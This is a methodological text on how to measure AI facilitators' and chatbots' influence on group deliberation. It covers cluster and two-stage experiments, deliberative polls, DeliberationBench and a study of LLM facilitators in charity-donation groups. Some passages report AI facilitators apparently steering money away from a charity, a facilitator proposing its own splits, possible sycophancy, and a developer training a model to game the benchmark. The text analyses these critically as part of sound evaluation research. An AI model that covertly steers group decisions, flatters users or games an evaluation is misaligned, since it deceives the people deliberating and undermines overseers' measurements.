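Detecting a change half as large takes roughly four times as many groups. With 70 groups per arm, an experiment can reliably detect only a change of about 23 points. Alsobay and colleagues had about that many in the host-city experiment, where groups with the LLM facilitator did eight points worse than groups without a facilitator. Detecting a true gap of that size would take about 480 groups per arm. Their null result therefore doesn't rule out an effect that would matter a great deal to anyone deploying an LLM facilitator.

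Researchers can gain precision by measuring members' votes as well as the group's decision, and by surveying members beforehand. In one of Fu and colleagues' simulations, adjusting for characteristics of the individuals and their groups cut the typical error from 0.65 to 0.45, about as much as doubling the number of groups would. The gain depends on how well those characteristics predict the outcome. Opinions before a discussion probably predict opinions after it fairly well, but they may predict a close group decision poorly.

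### Giving the AI to only some members

Cluster randomization measures the combined effect of the AI and the discussion that follows. To separate the two, researchers randomize twice. *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (Jiang, Imai and Malani, 2022) describes this *two-stage* design, in which a first lottery decides what share of each group will receive the treatment and a second decides which members. Jiang, Imai and Malani used it to study an expansion of public health insurance in India. The first lottery sorted 436 villages into three sets, in which 90%, 70% or 50% of households would be offered insurance, and the second picked the households. The trial could show how the share of neighbours with an offer affected a household. It could not show how a village with no offers would have fared, because every village had some.

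To measure how the AI affects members who never use it, an experiment also needs tables where nobody has it. Suppose researchers run many tables of nine. At some tables, nobody gets a private AI briefing, and at the others, three randomly chosen members do. Suppose 56% of members with a briefing support plan A, as do 53% of their tablemates without one and 47% of members at tables with no briefings. We write these percentages as Y(1, 3), Y(0, 3) and Y(0, 0), respectively.

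| Effect | Formula | In words | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Y(1, 3) − Y(0, 3) | What a briefing adds for a member whose table has three briefings | 56 − 53 = +3 |
| Spillover | Y(0, 3) − Y(0, 0) | What tablemates' briefings do to a member without one | 53 − 47 = +6 |
| Total | Y(1, 3) − Y(0, 0) | What a member's own briefing and the tablemates' briefings do together | 56 − 47 = +9 |
| Overall | [3 × Y(1, 3) + 6 × Y(0, 3)] / 9 − Y(0, 0) | The average change over everyone at a table with briefings | 54 − 47 = +7 |

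The total effect is the direct effect plus the spillover. An ordinary trial comparing members with and without a briefing at the same tables would find the +3 but miss most of the AI's influence on the vote, which is the +7.

Spillover of this relative size does occur. *Analyzing two-stage experiments in the presence of interference* (Basse and Feller, 2017) studied letters that told parents in Philadelphia how many days of school their child had missed. Of 3,876 households with at least two eligible students, a lottery picked about two thirds to receive letters, and a second lottery picked which child in each of those households the letters would be about. The spillover onto the other children was roughly 60 to 80% of the total effect, so comparing siblings within a household would have captured only the remaining 20 to 40%. Including the spillover lowered the estimated cost of an extra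 day at school from around $5 to around $3.

*Directional AI Advice* (2026) applies the same logic to AI in a medical experiment. The experiment randomly assigned two thirds of the physicians to an exposed group, then randomly gave half of those physicians' patients access to a chatbot before their appointments. Patients of the remaining physicians never had access. Among patients of exposed physicians, comparing those with and without access gives the direct effect. Comparing patients without access across the two groups of physicians shows whether seeing patients prepared by the AI changed how physicians treated their other patients.

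Two-stage designs suit an AI that members use individually, such as a private briefing or assistant. They don't work for an AI that chairs the meeting, because everyone hears it. If a coin flip decided whether each of nine members got a briefing, only one group in 512 would have no briefings, and the experiment could hardly estimate Y(0, 0). Vazquez-Bare shows that fixing the number of treated members in each group can give better estimates than simple random assignment when groups are moderately large. If there turns out to be no spillover, a two-stage experiment may be less precise than one that randomized individuals in the ordinary way.

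### Reshuffling the lottery

The standard errors above rely on many groups. In Fu and colleagues' simulations, the clustered 95% intervals contained the true effect only about 92% of the time with 20 groups of four people who influenced each other, and the assembly has 11 tables. A *randomization test* avoids the problem by using the lottery to work out what results chance could have produced.

Suppose a lottery gives five of 11 tables an AI facilitator, and support for plan A is higher at those five. If the AI had no effect on anybody, each table would have voted the same way whichever five the lottery had picked. Researchers can therefore calculate the difference in support that each of the 462 possible picks would have given. If only two of the other picks would have given a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 3/462, or 0.6%. The test is exact even with few tables,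 but 11 tables are too few for it to detect most modest effects.

Researchers may instead randomly assign who sits together, for example to test whether members change their minds more when they sit with people who already trust the AI. *Randomization tests for peer effects in group formation experiments* (Basse, Ding and colleagues, 2021) develops tests for such questions. It defines a person's *exposure* as the mix of traits among their groupmates. The tests could compare, say, people who have no groupmate who already trusts the AI with people who have one.

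A test that freely reshuffles people's exposures (how many of their tablemates trust the AI) can give wrong answers because some reshuffles match no possible seating. Suppose seven people, three of whom trust the AI, sit at one table of three and two tables of two. The three cannot each have exactly one trusting tablemate, because three people cannot split into pairs, but a free reshuffle can assign them those exposures. For several common designs, Basse and colleagues prove that the test is valid if it swaps exposures only among people who trust the AI and, separately, among those who don't. The test must also leave out people with two trusting tablemates, because the hypothesis is only that having zero and having one have the same effect.

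An assembly may seat members at random and then choose at random who gets an AI briefing. Xu and Basse (2021), in *Randomization inference for composite experiments with spillovers and peer effects*, extend the method to this case. A member's exposure now includes whether the member has a briefing, which tablemates have one and what those tablemates are like. There can be many such combinations, and a random draw may leave few people in the two that the researchers want to compare. Xu and Basse therefore choose the mix of tables in advance to put as many people as possible in those two. In some simulations, this raised statistical power by 80 percentage points over a valid but naive design.

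*Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (Liu and Shaikh, 2026) provides two tests for two-stage experiments. The first tests whether the spillover is zero for every person, and the second tests whether it stays below a chosen limit. The second could be more useful to an assembly, because its organisers may accept that AI briefings affect members who did not read them but want evidence that the effect is small.

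### What random seating reveals about members' influence

On 26 June 2010, the organisation AmericaSpeaks brought nearly 3,000 people together in 19 American cities to discuss the national debt. Organisers randomly assigned them to 339 tables of about ten, each with a trained moderator who kept order but offered no opinions. Participants gave their views on six ways of cutting the deficit when they arrived and again before they left. Researchers used the random seating to measure how much participants influenced each other.

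Because participants had been assigned to tables at random, the researchers could test how tablemates influenced each other. They estimated each participant's position on a left–right scale from the survey taken on arrival, averaged the positions of everyone else at the table, and tested whether that average predicted how the participant's views changed. Their statistical model separated real changes from the random variation in how people answer the same question twice. They could not simply compare tables by the arguments made there, because the arguments were not randomly assigned. People at a table may hear many conservative arguments because they are already moving that way.

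Participants across the political spectrum tended to move in a conservative direction at more conservative tables and in a liberal direction at more liberal ones. People who already leaned the same way as their table did not move further than the rest, so the researchers found no sign that like-minded tables drive their members to extremes. Tablemates' views on particular policies also shifted together, beyond what the left–right scale could explain. Participants filled in the last survey privately, which makes it less likely that they were only going along with the table. The causal findings held up in data from a similar 2007 event on health care in California.

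This is good evidence that discussion links tablemates' opinions, which is why the design effect matters. It does not measure the moderators' influence, since every table had a moderator. The researchers also had to assume that no outsider gave relevant information to some tables and not others, because that alone would make tablemates' views move together. An AI facilitator that writes a different summary for each table would violate this assumption. Unless an experiment also randomizes the AI, researchers cannot tell whether nine people persuaded each other or were all swayed by the same slanted summary.

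### When one group meets several conditions in turn

Groups are expensive to recruit, so experimenters may want to use each one more than once. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) distinguishes several designs. In a *parallel* design, each participant stays in one condition throughout. In a *crossover* design, each participant goes through several conditions in random order. An *interleaved* design randomizes the condition separately for each task, so a group might have the AI for its first and fourth decisions but not for its second and third.

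A crossover can need far fewer groups than a parallel design because it compares each group with itself. If the correlation between a group's results in two meetings is 0.5, a crossover needs about a quarter as many groups. In the example above, the 780 groups (390 in each arm) would fall to about 195.

The danger is *carry-over*, an effect of one condition that lasts into the next. A group that had an AI facilitator in its first meeting may keep taking turns as the AI had taught it, or remember an argument that the AI raised. Let τ be the AI's effect, π the change between the two meetings that would happen anyway (from practice or fatigue, say), and c the part of the AI's effect that persists into a later meeting without it. The difference between a group's result with the AI and its result without it is then

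- AI first: τ − π − c
- AI second: τ + π

In a crossover experiment, each group decides once with the AI and once without it. Averaging over equal numbers of groups in each order gives τ − c/2, where τ is the AI's effect and c is the carry-over from using the AI first. Randomizing the order removes the practice effect, π, but leaves half of the carry-over in the estimate. If the AI raises support for plan A by 6 points and 4 of those points persist, the crossover estimate will be 4 points. Giving every group the AI second avoids carry-over from the AI, but the result is τ + π, which counts the effect of practice as part of the AI's effect.

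Medical trials often leave a gap between treatments until the first drug has left the body. A gap helps less with discussions, because members who have changed their minds may never change them back. Using a new topic for each meeting removes the effect of remembered arguments, but not of habits formed in earlier meetings. Researchers can also analyse only the first meetings, where nothing has carried over, but then they lose the advantage of the crossover, which is that it needs fewer groups.

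An AI's effect on a group may change with exposure. To measure this, an experiment could keep some groups with the AI and others without it over several meetings and see whether the gap between them grows or shrinks. The gap may shrink if the AI's novelty wears off, and it may jump if the company behind the model updates it halfway through the study. A statistical model that allows for repeated measurements from the same people is not enough. It accounts for the similarity among those measurements, but *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* does not count it as dealing with effects that change with exposure.

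Staff can also cause carry-over. Human facilitators who work at AI tables in the morning and ordinary tables in the afternoon may bring the AI's methods with them. The experimenter can prevent this by assigning each facilitator to a single arm, but must then treat each facilitator's tables as one cluster, which leaves fewer independent data points.

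## What do the control groups of deliberative polls show?

Political scientists had to estimate what people would have thought without an intervention long before AI was used in meetings. In a *deliberative poll*, organisers survey a random sample of the public, give them balanced briefing material, bring them together for moderated small-group discussion and questions to experts, and then survey them again. James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford, proposed the method in the late 1980s, and the first poll took place in Britain in 1994. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has since run more than 150. Participants fill in confidential questionnaires rather than voting as a group, and the result is how far their answers moved between the two surveys.

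### From before-and-after to a proper control group

The simplest design compares participants only with themselves, before and after the event. In the assembly example, support for plan A fell from 54 to 52, so the measured effect of the event is a loss of two votes. That figure also includes the effects of anything else that happened between the two surveys, such as news, and of answering the same questions twice.

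A *quasi-control group* consists of people who did not attend but were not randomly assigned to stay away. They may be people who declined the invitation, or a fresh sample that organisers survey only at the end. Either group is exposed to the same news as the participants. But people who decline a weekend of political discussion probably differ from people who accept, and a fresh sample has no "before" answers, so a difference that already existed can look like an effect.

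The stronger design surveys a control group both before and after, and subtracts its change from the participants' change:

Effect = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

Statisticians call this a *difference-in-differences*. It removes any fixed gap between the two groups and any change that would have happened to both. The result still combines many effects, listed in the table.

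| Participants' change compared with | What the difference still mixes together |
|---|---|
| Nothing (before and after only) | The event, the news and the effect of answering twice |
| People who declined to come | The event and whatever made the others accept |
| A fresh sample surveyed at the end | The event, earlier differences between the samples and the effect of answering twice |
| Controls surveyed before and after | The whole event: being chosen, briefing, discussion, experts and moderators |
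| People who received only the briefing | Discussion, experts, moderators and the rest of the occasion |

Suppose the assembly's organisers also survey 99 similar people who stay at home, and 54 of them support plan A both times. The estimate is (52 − 54) − (54 − 54) = −2. The control group rules out the news as the cause. But the −2 combines the seven votes that discussion took away from plan A with the five that the AI added, and no control group that stays at home can separate these two effects.

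### America in One Room

The best-known poll with a control group surveyed twice is America in One Room, described in detail in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021). In September 2019, 526 registered voters from around the United States spent a long weekend at a hotel in Dallas. They discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13, and questioned panels of experts with opposing views. Before and after the weekend, they rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). A control group of 844 answered essentially the same questionnaire over about the same period, without the briefing or the discussions.

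The analysis concentrates on 26 proposals that split the parties sharply. To qualify, a proposal needed at least 15% of each party at opposite ends of the scale, and a majority of each party on opposite sides. These are the average ratings for three of them:

| Proposal | Democrats, before → after | Republicans, before → after | Gap between the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
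| Give every newborn a government savings bond | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 | 4.14 → 2.16 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade pact | 7.16 → 8.56 | 4.24 → 6.15 | 2.92 → 2.41 |

Some opinions shifted a lot over one weekend. Support for the savings bond among Democrats fell from 62% to 21%, although a Democratic presidential candidate had made it central to his campaign. The parties' averages moved closer on 22 of the 26 proposals. The gap on the Green New Deal grew from 4.59 to 4.98, but not significantly. The narrowing was mostly confined to the divisive proposals, since the parties moved significantly closer on only five of the other 21.

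The control group matters most for the people who started at the extremes. Someone who first answers 10 on a scale of 0 to 10 can only repeat that answer or move down, so even careless answering would make extreme partisans look more moderate in the second survey. Choosing the 26 proposals because the parties started far apart could also make the gap appear to narrow. Controls who gave extreme answers would move toward the middle in the same way, so subtracting their change is a fair test. After this adjustment, the narrowing remained significant on 20 of the 26 proposals for party members in general, and on all 26 for those who had started at 0 or 10.

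Fishkin and colleagues also asked how warmly people felt toward the other party. Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19.49 to 32.56 among those who went to Dallas and slipped from 21.75 to 21.06 among those who did not. The estimated effect is 13.07 − (−0.69) = 13.76 points. Subtracting the control group's change makes little difference here because people who stayed home barely changed their views, and the same was true of the policy questions.

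### Who went to Dallas

Random assignment only partly decided who attended the event, which the 2021 paper calls a national field experiment. According to Participedia's *America in One Room* (2022), an entry in an online database of public participation projects, the research organisation NORC drew a representative sample of registered voters and randomly assigned them to a treatment group or a control group. In the treatment group, 2,741 people completed the first questionnaire. The organisers then drew up the final list of delegates from those who were willing to come.

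A lottery determined who could be invited, but the people invited largely chose for themselves whether to go. The 526 who travelled were about 19% of the treatment group. The control group consists of everyone the lottery placed there, including people who would never have given up a weekend to attend. Attrition also differed, with 99.4% of the delegates completing the second questionnaire, compared with 76.7% of the controls.

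When people can turn down a treatment, the standard remedy is to compare everyone the lottery assigned to the treatment with everyone it assigned to the control group, whether or not they attended. If only attendance changes opinions, a two-point shift among the 19% who attended averages out to about 0.38 points across the whole treatment group, and dividing by 0.19 recovers the two points. But this requires a second survey of the invited people who stayed at home, and Participedia lists second questionnaires only for the delegates and the controls.

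This probably does little damage to the results for the weekend itself. If a fifth of the controls were the sort of people who would have gone, and the Republicans among them had dropped as much on the refugee question without the event as the delegates did with it (2.33 points), the average for Republican controls would have fallen by about 0.45 points even if nobody else moved. That would be hard to miss in a group whose answers changed very little. But a natural drift of half a point among those willing to attend would move the control average by only a tenth of a point, which could easily go unnoticed. The big shifts are therefore safe, but the small ones could partly reflect such drift.

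Selection is a bigger problem for generalising. The poll measures how views changed among the fifth of people who were willing to take part, but it is meant to show what the whole public would think if it had the chance to consider an issue properly. The other four-fifths might have been harder to persuade, or might have taken the discussions in a different direction. An assembly that tests an AI facilitator on volunteers has the same problem.

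The problem grows with time. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, followed both groups through the 2020 presidential election. They averaged each person's answers on the 26 divisive proposals into one score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). Ten months after Dallas, the delegates' scores had moved a good part of the way back toward their starting point, and the difference from the controls seems to have disappeared. But a month before the election, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points among the delegates and by 3.8 among the controls.

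That gap is much too large to be sampling noise, but it compares two groups at a single moment, and if they were made up of different sorts of people, their views could have drifted apart over the year on their own. The researchers found that the differences in background between the groups stayed stable from one survey to the next, so uneven dropout does not explain the gap. At the start, the groups did not differ significantly on five of seven questions of general political knowledge. The researchers also trained a statistical model on the controls' characteristics and 2019 opinions, then used it to predict how the delegates would vote. The model predicted most delegates' votes well but underestimated support for Biden among those who had started near the middle, especially those without a college degree.

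Fishkin and colleagues' explanation is that the weekend made these people more politically engaged. It might have, but centrists who accept an invitation to discuss politics for three days may also differ from other centrists in ways that a 2019 questionnaire would not pick up. Randomizing attendance among people who had already agreed to come would have shown which explanation was right.

### Briefing or discussion?

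Even with perfect random assignment, comparing delegates with controls would have measured the effect of the whole weekend. Delegates received a booklet, knew they had been picked from the entire country, flew to Dallas, attracted press attention, met people from the other party and questioned experts. The controls had none of this, so the comparison cannot show which part changed the delegates' minds. According to Participedia's entry, the controls also received the briefing materials, which would have brought the comparison much closer to isolating the effect of the discussions. But Fishkin and colleagues write that the controls did not receive them, and their account is more reliable because they ran the event.

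The 2021 paper gives three reasons for bringing participants to a hotel instead of only giving them the booklet. In earlier polls that separated the parts of the treatment, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. In a partisan setting, information alone may also entrench people's views. Finally, the purpose is to find out what people would think under good conditions, and balanced information is only one of those conditions.

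The last answer is fair for someone who wants to know what an informed public would think, because that person doesn't need to know which part of the event changed people's views. It doesn't help someone who wants to know what effect a facilitator had. As at the AmericaSpeaks event, every group in Dallas had a trained moderator. More than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group with his or her own views. That is reassuring about the moderators' conduct, but participants cannot know what their group would have concluded under a different moderator. All the delegates also read the same booklet and heard the same panels. If the booklet was biased, its influence would look like the public's considered judgment, and a control group at home could not reveal it.

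The answer about information rests partly on an experiment reported in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, 2010). The experiment was part of a deliberative poll of 133 residents of New Haven, Connecticut, and the surrounding towns. The issues were the expansion of the local airport, which people already argued about, and the sharing of tax revenue between towns, which hardly anybody had considered. Half of the participants discussed revenue sharing first and the airport second, and the other half did the reverse. A survey between the sessions made it possible to compare people who had discussed an issue with people who had not yet discussed it. Both halves had accepted the invitation, received the briefing and turned up, so being chosen to take part could not explain any difference between them.

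On-site discussion had a much larger effect on revenue sharing than on the airport, where it was slight. That makes sense, since people who have heard the arguments for years have less to learn from one more conversation. It suggests that an AI that briefs or chairs a group has the most room to influence it on obscure questions, where members are also least able to notice a slanted summary. But the experiment was small, with two halves of about 66 people each. A comparison of that size reliably detects only differences of roughly half a standard deviation or more, and clustering by discussion group raises that threshold, so slight effects are hard to tell from none.

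Esterling, Neblo and Jewell (2025) went further in separating the effects of information, reflection and discussion. With the cooperation of two sitting US senators, they recruited several hundred of the senators' constituents to deliberate on immigration reform. They randomly assigned people to an online public discussion, to deliberation on their own, or to a control group that received only information. Public deliberation brought more benefits than deliberating alone across several measures. This is evidence that talking adds something to reading and reflecting, at least online and on a topic as familiar as immigration.

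Researchers can isolate the effect of an AI facilitator by giving every arm the same briefing, invitation and discussion time and varying only the facilitator. A control group that stays home is still useful, because it shows whether the event as a whole had any effect.

### Using the polls to judge an AI

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls as a standard for judging chatbots' influence, which can be good or bad. Someone who changes their mind because a chatbot explained a complicated policy seems better off, while someone it tricked does not. People disagree about which direction is right on any political issue, but they may agree that a deliberative poll is a fair way of changing minds. The paper therefore tests whether chatbots move people in the same directions as the polls do.

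The researchers took 65 proposals on 12 topics from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. One was America in One Room. Another, a forum Meta sponsored on how AI chatbots should behave, supplied half of the topics. They recruited 4,088 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant rated the proposals on one topic, chatted with one of six language models and rated the proposals again. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, xAI's Grok 4, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek V3.1, all since superseded by newer versions.

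Three quarters of the participants discussed their assigned topic, while the other quarter, the control group, chatted about travel. This is a better control than no conversation, particularly for the questions about chatbots, because talking to a chatbot could itself change people's views of them. The model's only instruction in the topic conversations was not to reveal its name or maker, since the researchers wanted to see its ordinary behaviour. These conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

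About 44% of the people who discussed their topic reported that the chat had changed their views. Ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the American political questions and 1.30 on the chatbot questions. These averages overstate the chat's influence because they ignore direction, so someone who wavers between a 6 and a 7 for no reason adds a full point. Compared with the travel arm, the models shifted views significantly, though by less than in earlier research that told models to persuade.

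The main result is that proposals whose average support rose in the polls also tended to gain support in the chats, and those that lost support tended to lose it. The association was significant for the political questions (p = 0.02) and for the chatbot questions (p = 0.01). In the travel arm, there was no evidence of it for either set (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26). Hewitt and colleagues conclude that discussing the issue caused the match. This is likely, but the p-values support it less strongly than they appear to, because a significant result in one arm and an insignificant one in the other do not establish that the arms differ. The travel arm also had only about a third as many people, so its averages are noisier and a real association would be harder to detect there.

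The chats do not seem to have brought people's opinions closer together, as the original polls had, and may have pushed them apart. The standard deviation of people's ratings fell by 0.13 in the polls, but after the chats it rose by 0.11 on the political questions and 0.10 on the chatbot questions. The rise was significant compared with before the chats (p < 0.01), but not compared with the travel arm (p = 0.07), so the chats may not have caused all of it. The polls also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, while the chats left it about the same (+0.03, p = 0.71).

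Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, could be the reason, but they did not test this. Participants in Dallas sat with strangers from the other party, who are less likely than a model to agree with everything they say.

### Does a match in direction make influence legitimate?

The argument for the benchmark is that deliberative polls change minds by a legitimate process, so an AI whose influence resembles theirs is probably acceptable. Its weak step is inferring a legitimate process from a similar result. For example, one of the 65 proposals was a savings bond for newborns, and its average rating across all the delegates in Dallas, who had heard the strongest case on both sides, fell from 5.08 to 2.46. A chatbot that explained the cost of the bonds would move people in the same direction, but so would one that invented a corruption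 scandal about them, and both would count as agreeing with the poll on the benchmark.

A poll gets its legitimacy from balanced material, neutral moderators and the chance to hear from people who disagree, and the direction of the shift doesn't show whether any of these were present. Hewitt and colleagues accept this. They call the match *prima facie* evidence, meaning evidence that counts until something overturns it, and they note that models may change beliefs in quite different ways from a poll. They also advise against training models to score well on the benchmark. A developer could teach a model to talk people toward the published poll results, and it would get an excellent score by doing what the benchmark is meant to detect.

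A match might also have a common cause. Experts choose what goes into a poll's briefing materials, and language models learn from text that probably includes much of what those experts read and wrote. If the materials and the model lean the same way, they will move people the same way, and comparing them cannot reveal the lean. Hewitt and colleagues concede that nobody can choose briefing materials from a "view from nowhere".

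A mismatch doesn't prove that something is wrong, either. An AI could supply a fact that the poll's briefing missed, and move people the other way for good reasons. Opinions also go out of date quickly. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration, the subject of some of the most striking shifts in Dallas, because the relevant facts had changed since the poll. If the delegates' own shifts had largely faded after ten months, it's not obvious that their opinions on the last afternoon should be the standard for judging a chatbot years later. And all of the data come from the United States, where people may have different ideas about acceptable influence than people elsewhere.

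The average also doesn't show whether a group's members have moved apart. If two people who both rated a proposal 5 move to 4, the average falls by one point, just as it does if one moves to 1 and the other to 7. The benchmark's main test treats the two cases alike, although the first pair could probably still agree on something. The study's separate test of the spread is therefore more informative, and the models did worse on it.

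The benchmark is best used to flag cases for review. If a model moved people strongly against the polls on one proposal, especially if the model's maker stood to gain, somebody should read the transcripts. The six models' average effects showed no such warning sign and differed little from one another, which is mildly reassuring about those models in that setting.

DeliberationBench, however, studied one person talking with one chatbot. When an AI chairs a table of nine, everyone hears the same summary at once, and members then repeat it, dispute it or build on it, so opinion change in a private chat may be a poor guide to opinion change at the table. Deliberative polls don't measure group decisions either, because their participants never vote as a group. DeliberationBench therefore compares only changes in individual opinion, and a model could match the polls on every proposal and still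 change which plan an assembly adopts.

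## What changes when the AI is compared with no AI or with a human facilitator?

A control group that does not meet cannot isolate an AI facilitator's effect, so several research teams have kept the meeting the same and varied only the help the group receives. They have compared an AI facilitator with no facilitator, a written reminder, an exercise done alone and a human facilitator. These comparisons suit different decisions. A committee that has never had a facilitator wants to know whether adding an AI changes anything, and may also want to know whether it does more than a free line on the agenda asking everyone to share what they know. An organisation that already pays facilitators needs to know how the AI differs from the people it would replace.

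### Adding an AI to a group with no facilitator

In the charity experiment, Parisi and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared AI facilitators with no facilitator. They left out human facilitators because hardly anyone hires one for a five-minute meeting. The main study, in November 2025, had 225 groups of three people. Each group held three five-minute text discussions, one without a facilitator and one with each of two AI facilitators, in random order. Each discussion covered three of nine charities, and each member privately divided a budget among them before and after. These divisions determined how the researchers split a real donation, with more weight given to groups that agreed more.

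Both facilitators ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The summarising facilitator recapped members' views and suggested next steps, but was instructed not to propose amounts. The principles facilitator watched for six problems, such as one person dominating or the group agreeing without giving reasons, and intervened when it detected one. The consensus score in the table runs from 0 to 100, where 100 means all three members divided the money identically.

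| Condition | Consensus before → after | Words by the three members | Words by the facilitator | Share for the Global Fund for Women, against no facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No facilitator | 51.8 → 80.7 | 134 | 0 | |
| Summarising | 50.4 → 82.2 | 128 | 186 | −3.8 points |
| Principles | 51.1 → 77.5 | 132 | 120 | −5.5 points |

Neither facilitator changed consensus significantly. Groups with the principles facilitator gained slightly less on this measure than groups with no facilitator, although Parisi and colleagues describe the effects on consensus as consistently positive. The median score after an unfacilitated discussion was already 100, which left little room for improvement. The median may have been this high partly because every group had a reason to agree.

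The women's charity still received less. If all groups had equal weight, the two shifts together would have cost it about $65 of the $6,281 donated in this study. It actually received $712.

These two results are compatible because a consensus score measures how close members are to one another, not where they end up. Three people who each give a charity 40% agree perfectly, and so do three people who each give it 20%. In the assembly example, the vote is 52 to 47 for plan A with the AI and 47 to 52 without it. A different plan wins, but the margin is five votes both times, so a measure of agreement would show no effect. A researcher who wants to detect steering has to record how much support each option gets.

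### How a summary might move money

Parisi and colleagues attribute the shift to the facilitators' tendency to restate outlying proposals. When a group has five minutes to decide and is rewarded for agreeing, accepting a split the facilitator has just typed out is the easiest option.

One transcript, from a smaller companion study, shows how this could happen. Three people had to divide money between two animal charities and one that houses orphans. One member opened with 40/40/20, and another had chosen 50/50/0 but was willing to change. The facilitator restated both splits and asked if the group would be comfortable with 50/50/0, and all three accepted within about half a minute. But the facilitator had also twice invited the group to make a case for the orphans. The first member had offered to switch to 50/50 before the facilitator proposed anything, so the group might well have reached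 that split by itself.

In another transcript, a facilitator running on GPT-5 mini opened by offering three splits of its own, one labelled "urgent need" and another "prevention & long-term", and a member picked one of them. Its only instruction was to help the group reach an exact split. The facilitators in the main study had instructions not to introduce their own ideas, so their influence would have to be subtler.

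Repeating outlying proposals could push a charity's share up or down, so this explanation doesn't show why the women's charity lost. The charity also lost more with the principles facilitator, whose most common interventions were checking whether the group really agreed and asking members to respond to one another, than with the summarising facilitator, which would be expected to repeat more proposals. Parisi and colleagues also observe larger shifts for charities on which unfacilitated groups varied more. That fits their explanation, since those charities would attract more outlying proposals, but chance also produces larger gaps where the numbers vary more. Randomizing whether the facilitator may repeat members' numbers would test the explanation directly.

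### Could chance explain the charity result?

The exploratory charity result remains significant after correcting for its eighteen possible comparisons. The correction requires a p-value below about 0.003, and the reported p-values are below 0.001. However, those p-values may be too small.

Each group covered all nine charities in three discussions of three, so it discussed the Global Fund for Women only once. Although every group experienced all three conditions, the 5.5-point gap compares about 75 groups that had the principles facilitator when they discussed that charity with about 75 others that had no facilitator when they discussed it. Parisi and colleagues used Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that the two sets of data are equally spread out. They don't specify whether their sample for each condition was the 75 groups or the 225 people in them.

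Members of a group usually finished in close agreement, so three members' answers carry little more information than one. If the test treated members as independent, the standard error could be too small by a factor of up to 1.7 (the square root of three). At that maximum, a result that just reached p = 0.001 would have a p-value of about 0.06.

The test appears to have counted individual people, not groups. With 75 groups in each condition, a 3.8-point gap reaches p < 0.001 only if the groups' average shares for that charity have a standard deviation of about 7 points or less. That seems too small, because a single charity's share ranges from zero to half in the published transcripts. With 225 people in each condition, the standard deviation could be as high as 12 points, which is more plausible.

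If the analysis treated people as the unit, then in the worst case the 3.8-point gap is not significant even before correcting for multiple comparisons, and the 5.5-point gap has a p-value of around 0.006, which is not significant after correcting for eighteen comparisons. The evidence for steering is therefore weaker than it looks, although the true p-values may be lower than these, since "below 0.001" could mean far below and group members did not always agree completely.

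The women's charity received a smaller share with either facilitator than with none. These two results aren't independent, because Parisi and colleagues measured both against the same 75 unfacilitated groups. If those groups happened to include unusually many supporters of the charity, both facilitators would appear to have steered money away from it.

Reanalysing the data could settle much of this. Every member divided the money both before and after the discussion, but the reported gaps use only the later answers. Subtracting the earlier answers would remove any accidental difference in starting preferences. Researchers could also reshuffle the order of the three conditions within each group, recalculate all eighteen gaps each time, and count how often the largest gap is at least as big as the largest one observed. This single test would keep groups whole and account for the number of comparisons.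 Carry-over is less of a worry, because members who picked up habits from a facilitator and kept them in the unfacilitated round would probably make the gap smaller.

The companion study compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini as facilitators in 68 groups. Every discussion had one of these AI facilitators, but Parisi and colleagues report that Gemini raised the share of an animal-welfare charity relative to an "all-human baseline" without explaining where that baseline came from. It could be members' own answers before the discussion, in which case the shift includes any effect of the discussion itself. It could also be the unfacilitated groups in the main study, but people were not randomly assigned between the two studies. Until the source is clear, the animal-welfare result is not evidence that Gemini steered the groups.

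### Does the AI do more than a reminder?

An AI facilitator also brings reminders to a meeting and a signal that somebody is paying attention. An *active control* is an arm that receives some of these extras without the feature being tested. In the host-city experiment, Alsobay and colleagues used a short message as the active control. It asked members to share everything they knew, because others might have different information. The instructions for the LLM facilitator, which ran on GPT-4o, included the same reminder. The difference between those two arms shows what the facilitator added by posting every 90 seconds, calling on people and keeping a tally of pros and cons.

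Alsobay and colleagues scored each favourable fact as +1 and each unfavourable one as −1, so they could work out which city a group should have chosen given the facts it raised.

| Arm | Facts raised, against no facilitator | Groups where every member added a fact | Groups whose raised facts favoured the best city | Groups that chose the best city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No facilitator | | 39% | 60% | 31% |
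| Written message | +1.3 | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| Human facilitator | +0.4 | 47% | 47% | 30% |
| LLM facilitator | +2.9 | 61% | 63% | 23% |

Groups raised 2.9 more facts with the LLM facilitator than with no facilitator, but only 1.6 more than with the written message. The message alone may therefore account for nearly half of the gain, although its effect of 1.3 facts was not statistically significant. Whether the LLM appears to improve the decision also depends on the baseline. Groups with the LLM chose the best city 8 percentage points less often than groups with no facilitator, 7 points less often than groups with a human, and 2 points more often than groups with the message. All three of these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

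GPT-4o also counted the mentions of facts. It agreed with the researchers' hand labels on 95% of 272 messages, and every disagreement was an implicit mention it had missed. If people state their facts outright when a facilitator calls on them and only hint at them otherwise, the count would slightly exaggerate the facilitator's effect.

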